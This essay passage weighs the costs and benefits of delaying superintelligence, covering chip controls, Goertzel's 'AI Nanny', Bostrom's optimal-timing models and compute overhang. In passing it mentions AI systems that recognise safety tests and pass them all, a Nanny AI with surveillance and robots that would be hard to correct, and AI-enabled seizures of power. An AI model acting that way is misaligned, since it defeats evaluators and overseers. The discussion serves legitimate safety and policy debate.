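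For now, the politics do not favor a ban. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, but her party does not control the White House. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That statement commits China to nothing specific. Their meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and it came days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips.

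These restrictions may also make a later treaty harder to enforce. TechRadar reports that they now cover processors that Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If it succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain, much of it inside a country with good reason to keep the details secret. In the meantime, the restrictions reduce the computing power available to American companies' main rivals, so Washington is unlikely to give them up in exchange for a promise it can't check.

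### The AI Nanny

If governments can't enforce a delay, an AI might be able to. Ben Goertzel, a longtime artificial general intelligence researcher, proposed this option in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, but not vastly so, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of a large force of robots. Its main task would be to stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission. It would also help to end disease and scarcity.

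Goertzel would give the Nanny strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misunderstood its goals. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

In Yudkowsky's terms, this plan needs only one group. Merkle's holdouts would not matter, because the Nanny would find and stop them even if they had agreed to nothing. The plan also avoids some of the difficulties of Friendly AI. If a system hardly changes itself, its goals don't have to survive a long chain of successors, and Löb's theorem is no obstacle if the system never has to approve a successor that reasons as it does.

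Critics find the proposal circular. People want a delay because they don't yet know how to give a powerful machine the right goals and be sure it will keep them. The Nanny would need such goals from the first day, and it would have more power over people than any government ever has. If its designers could make it trustworthy, they would already have solved much of the problem the delay was meant to give them time to work on. Otherwise, the Nanny could itself cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent, and its robots and surveillance would make it very hard to correct.

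Limiting the Nanny's intelligence doesn't fully answer this. The Nanny must still be clever enough to detect secret projects run by people who may have advanced AI of their own, and to judge which research is dangerous. If rivals improve, it may have to improve too, which brings back the difficulties the limit was meant to avoid. It would also need the consent of governments that can't yet agree on chip inspections, or a builder willing to impose it on them.

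Inspectors could use much weaker AI systems to search electricity records and chip registers for hidden data centres. These systems would not control any robots, and people would decide what to do about anything the systems found.

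## What would delay cost, and when would it be worth it?

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence might find cures that would save many of them, so even an enforceable ban could result in deaths. How much this counts against a ban depends on whether the ban ever ends. A ten-year delay denies those cures to people who die in the meantime, but everyone alive afterwards could still receive them. Permanent relinquishment denies them to everyone, so it needs a much stronger argument.

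### If all future lives count

Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* with a case for hurrying. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars, and that each could support about 10^10 people. That makes 10^23 people at any one time. If each lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling these stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

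But Bostrom wrote that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, as much as one extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose on average. On this view, a pause of a few decades would lose almost nothing and would be worthwhile if it made extinction even slightly less likely.

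The proviso matters because a decade of waiting might add more danger from war or engineered disease than it removes from AI, in which case the same reasoning supports going faster. The reasoning also depends on counting people who will exist only if somebody brings them into existence, and many philosophers deny that we owe such people anything. It doesn't support a permanent ban either, because a ban might permanently and drastically limit what humanity could become, which Bostrom counts as an existential risk.

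### If only people now alive count

People alive today can't wait ten million years for superintelligence. To benefit from it, they need humanity to survive and to be alive themselves when it arrives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out what would be best for them. Bostrom compares their situation to that of a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison.

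He assumes that an average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let x be the probability that it goes badly. Building it now lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97 per cent is worth taking. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

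This compares building now with never building. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m the yearly death rate before superintelligence and n the rate afterwards. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom sets m at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, and n at 1/1,400. Some of his results are:

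| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

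A long delay makes sense only if the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk falls very fast, a short delay is enough to finish the safety work, and if it doesn't fall at all, people die during the delay and the technology gets no safer.

The recommendations are not very robust. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, launching now gives an expected 1,120 years of life, and waiting the recommended eight months adds less than one year. The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount future years at 3 per cent a year, as Bostrom does in a later version, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent with no safety progress, that discounting changes the advice from launching now to never launching, unless life afterwards would be twice as good.

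Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is also too high for short delays. People have an average of 40 years left, but most of their deaths will come late in that period. At his rate, about 200 million of the 8 billion people now alive would die in the next year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million, or roughly 0.8 per cent. Using 0.8 per cent in the formula raises the best wait in the same example from eight months to nearly eleven years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it would still be years.

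### What a year of waiting has to buy

A simpler calculation shows when the two moral views disagree. Suppose that building superintelligence now has an 80 per cent chance of success, and that waiting a year would raise this to 82 per cent if safety research goes well but only 80.5 per cent if it goes badly. Someone who counts all future lives subtracts from that gain the chance that another catastrophe strikes during the year, say 0.1 per cent, while someone who counts only the living subtracts the 0.8 per cent chance that a given person dies. Both views therefore favour waiting if the research will go well, but only the first does if it will go badly.

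| What the wait costs | Build now | Wait, if success rises to 0.82 | Wait, if success rises to 0.805 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent risk of another catastrophe | 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.804 |
| 0.8 per cent chance that a living person dies | 0.80 | 0.813 | 0.799 |

Someone who counts future lives and someone who doesn't should both wait if research goes well. If it goes badly, the first should still wait, but for the second the case for waiting narrowly fails. They disagree only when a year of delay adds between about 0.08 and 0.65 of a percentage point of safety. Outside that range, counting future lives doesn't change the answer, and people who argue about delay are arguing about how much safety a year adds.

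In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) reasoned similarly and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher risk. Binder therefore worried that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, presumably because a developer who had been too frightened to launch might then go ahead.

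### Who gets to decide?

An average also hides large differences between people. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying this year and loses almost nothing by waiting. A patient with a one-in-four chance of dying this year would be worse off waiting, even if the year made superintelligence perfectly safe, because the chance of surviving would be 75% rather than the 80% from launching now. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people do, and that a policy which gives priority to the worst off would make the launch earlier.

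Many old people would not want to risk their grandchildren's lives to be cured themselves. Bostrom replies that young people also love their grandparents, so these concerns roughly cancel out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive, while he also cares about future generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anybody builds superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

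In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another participant answered that most people do care mainly about those now alive, and cited a survey in which respondents, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom wrote that he was not defending the view that only existing people matter, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view and so worth working out separately.

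That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and the paper says that it does not by itself support any policy. Readers may forget that qualification. Clark (2026) summarized the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". He added that slowing down might make sense at the very end. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the companies developing superintelligence.

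### How much safety would a year buy?

Bostrom thinks the safety value of a delay depends on when it happens. Before anyone has a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study the system itself, test it as they gradually increase its abilities, and use it to speed up their own work. He expects rapid safety gains for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. His recommendation, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly before full deployment.

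A plan to pause just before launch suits a system that can be left unused while people study it. But a company with a self-improving system may find that it is already helping to design the next one, leaving no clear point between having the system and launching it. The plan also assumes rapid gains in safety during the pause, which nobody has tested. Some of those gains would come from AI systems doing safety research, and people would have to check that work under great pressure. The company would also have to recognize when to stop, and Anthropic has told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

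Bostrom thinks that if a pause comes too early and seems to achieve nothing, people will be less willing to pause again when it would help more. He also expects badly designed rules to fill the time with paperwork. A year that researchers spend on compliance forms could easily reduce the risk by less than the 0.65 of a point needed to make the delay worthwhile for living people.

Tests can make waiting more useful, because a company can launch early if the results are good and hold back if they are bad. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30 per cent of the time, so a very dangerous system fails repeatedly. The model leaves out systems that recognize the tests and pass them all.

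#### Chips that pile up

A pause on training can also make the next jump in AI capability larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years, but the computing power available for them keeps growing at that rate and better algorithms keep adding their threefold yearly gain. The first company to train a model afterwards could use about 20 times as much computing power and get nine times as much out of it, an effective increase of about 180-fold. Without the pause, companies would have spread that increase over several generations of models, and people could have learned from each one.

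People who make this argument call the unused capacity an overhang. The overhang is a much stronger objection to some pauses than to others. If the pause also stops the growth in chips, the jump falls from 180-fold to ninefold, and restrictions on algorithm research like those in MIRI's draft treaty would shrink it further. Companies would probably order fewer chips anyway if they could not train larger models, though they would still want some to run existing ones. Governments could also end the pause in stages. If they let effective computing power triple every six months, the 180-fold jump would take more than two years, but they would have to keep inspectors in place after the pause officially ended.

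#### Leads that run out

Waiting may also change who builds the system. In the example, the careful company raises its chance of success from 0.80 to 0.82 by waiting a year. If a less careful rival has a 0.60 chance of success, and waiting carries more than about a 9 per cent chance of letting that rival finish first, then waiting lowers the overall chance of success. If the year adds only half a percentage point to the careful company's chance, the limit is about 2.4 per cent.

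Bostrom finds it fairly attractive for a leading company to pause and work on safety until a competitor catches up, which requires no inspectors. But he thinks leads are now only a few months long, and a three-month pause would add only about a quarter as much safety as a year-long one. A government can impose a longer pause on all companies, but if it exempts national security work, development may move to the armed forces, where outsiders see less of it. Bostrom is more hopeful about two leading countries agreeing to stop their large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle.

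### Protection first

A delay is more useful if people use it to change the order in which technologies arrive, as differential technological development aims to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives examples of protection against engineered diseases. Governments could install far-ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air, stockpile protective equipment and build systems to detect new pathogens. These measures would help whether the disease came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an AI system.

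Not every danger has such a remedy. According to the paper, swarms of small armed drones are currently much cheaper to build than to stop. A superintelligence could also attack in a way nobody had prepared for, so protective technology works best against people and against AI systems that are not vastly more capable than the defenders. Some protective tools are AI programs, such as those that advise officials or help negotiators reach agreements, and a pause on all AI development would delay these too.

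Medicine belongs on the list too, because fewer people would die during a delay if medicine were better. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry roughly the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He thinks such a quick improvement is unlikely, since new treatments need long trials. Still, a rule that held back self-improving systems but let doctors use existing AI would help Kurzweil's cancer patients and weaken the case against delay.

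### Decisions that people would have to rush

So far "success" has meant only that people survive and benefit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a fast explosion would bring many other hard-to-reverse decisions, which it calls grand challenges. It argues that AI would more likely than not compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and applies that speed to the past century as an illustration. Scientists would have tested an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide they would have chosen a far riskier course.

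The comparison is generous, because people would not think ten times as fast during an intelligence explosion. The paper suggests imagining instead that technology developed at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Some of the challenges concern power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but an automated army and civil service might never refuse. Whoever controlled the first superintelligence could use it to take over one or more countries. Other challenges involve questions that hardly any institution has considered. If AI systems deserve political rights, giving each copy a vote would let whichever system copied itself fastest win elections. If companies can mine asteroids and send probes to other stars, the first to arrive may keep what they find indefinitely.

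An aligned superintelligence could help with much of this, but some decisions would come before it existed, and others depend on acting early. The paper says agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. This is plausible, since a country that has already won has little reason to share. Legislatures and treaty conferences also follow their own schedules, even when they get good advice.

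The paper recommends preparation and does not claim that rapid progress is worse than ordinary progress. But its argument implies that a year's delay could help in ways other than alignment research. Suppose that alignment research during the year raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point, and that new safeguards against a coup raise it by another point. The total is then 0.815, or 0.808 after subtracting the people who die in the meantime, so waiting is better whether or not those deaths are counted. The year adds the extra point only if someone works on the safeguards.

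### Giving it up for good

Permanent relinquishment would lose all the benefits of the technology, not just a few years of them. If only people alive now count, the loss is that they would each die after an ordinary lifespan. If all future lives count, the loss depends on whether people could eventually settle other star systems and cure their diseases without superintelligence. They might do so slowly, in which case the loss would be far smaller than Bostrom's vast numbers imply.

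People would also remain exposed to every other danger while the ban lasted. In the worked example, building superintelligence now carries a 20 per cent risk. If other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, their cumulative risk reaches that level after about 223 years. At 0.01 per cent a year, it takes more than 2,200 years. This comparison assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove the other dangers, but according to Forethought's paper, the yearly risk of global catastrophe is likely to rise for many years during a technology explosion.

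Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. This risk grows with the length of the pause. If there were a 0.2 per cent chance each year that officials would turn the inspection system into a lasting tyranny, the total risk would be about 4 per cent over 20 years and 63 per cent over 500. The surveillance would probably also have to become more intrusive as algorithms improved. Forethought's paper adds that AI-assisted surveillance and lie detection could help a regime stay in power for an extremely long time. A government enforcing a permanent ban would have good reason to want those tools.

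Supporters of relinquishment can answer that these costs don't matter if the alternative is extinction. They would be right if extinction were nearly certain and no research could change that. People killed by the technology would not benefit from its cures, and a harsh government is better than extinction, at least if it eventually falls. In Bostrom's model, when the risk is 99 per cent and there is no safety progress, never launching is the best choice even for people who care only about their own lifespans.

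It is hard to know that the risk will never come down. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, so their reasons support a very long delay rather than a permanent ban. Someone who wants to stop for ever has to believe either that researchers will still have no safe method in a thousand years or, like McKibben, that people should not want the benefits.

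A long delay could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge will usually be healthy enough to wait another decade, and by then others like them will have taken their place. With an expiry date, supporters would have to argue for every extension, but companies would also know exactly how long to keep stockpiling chips.
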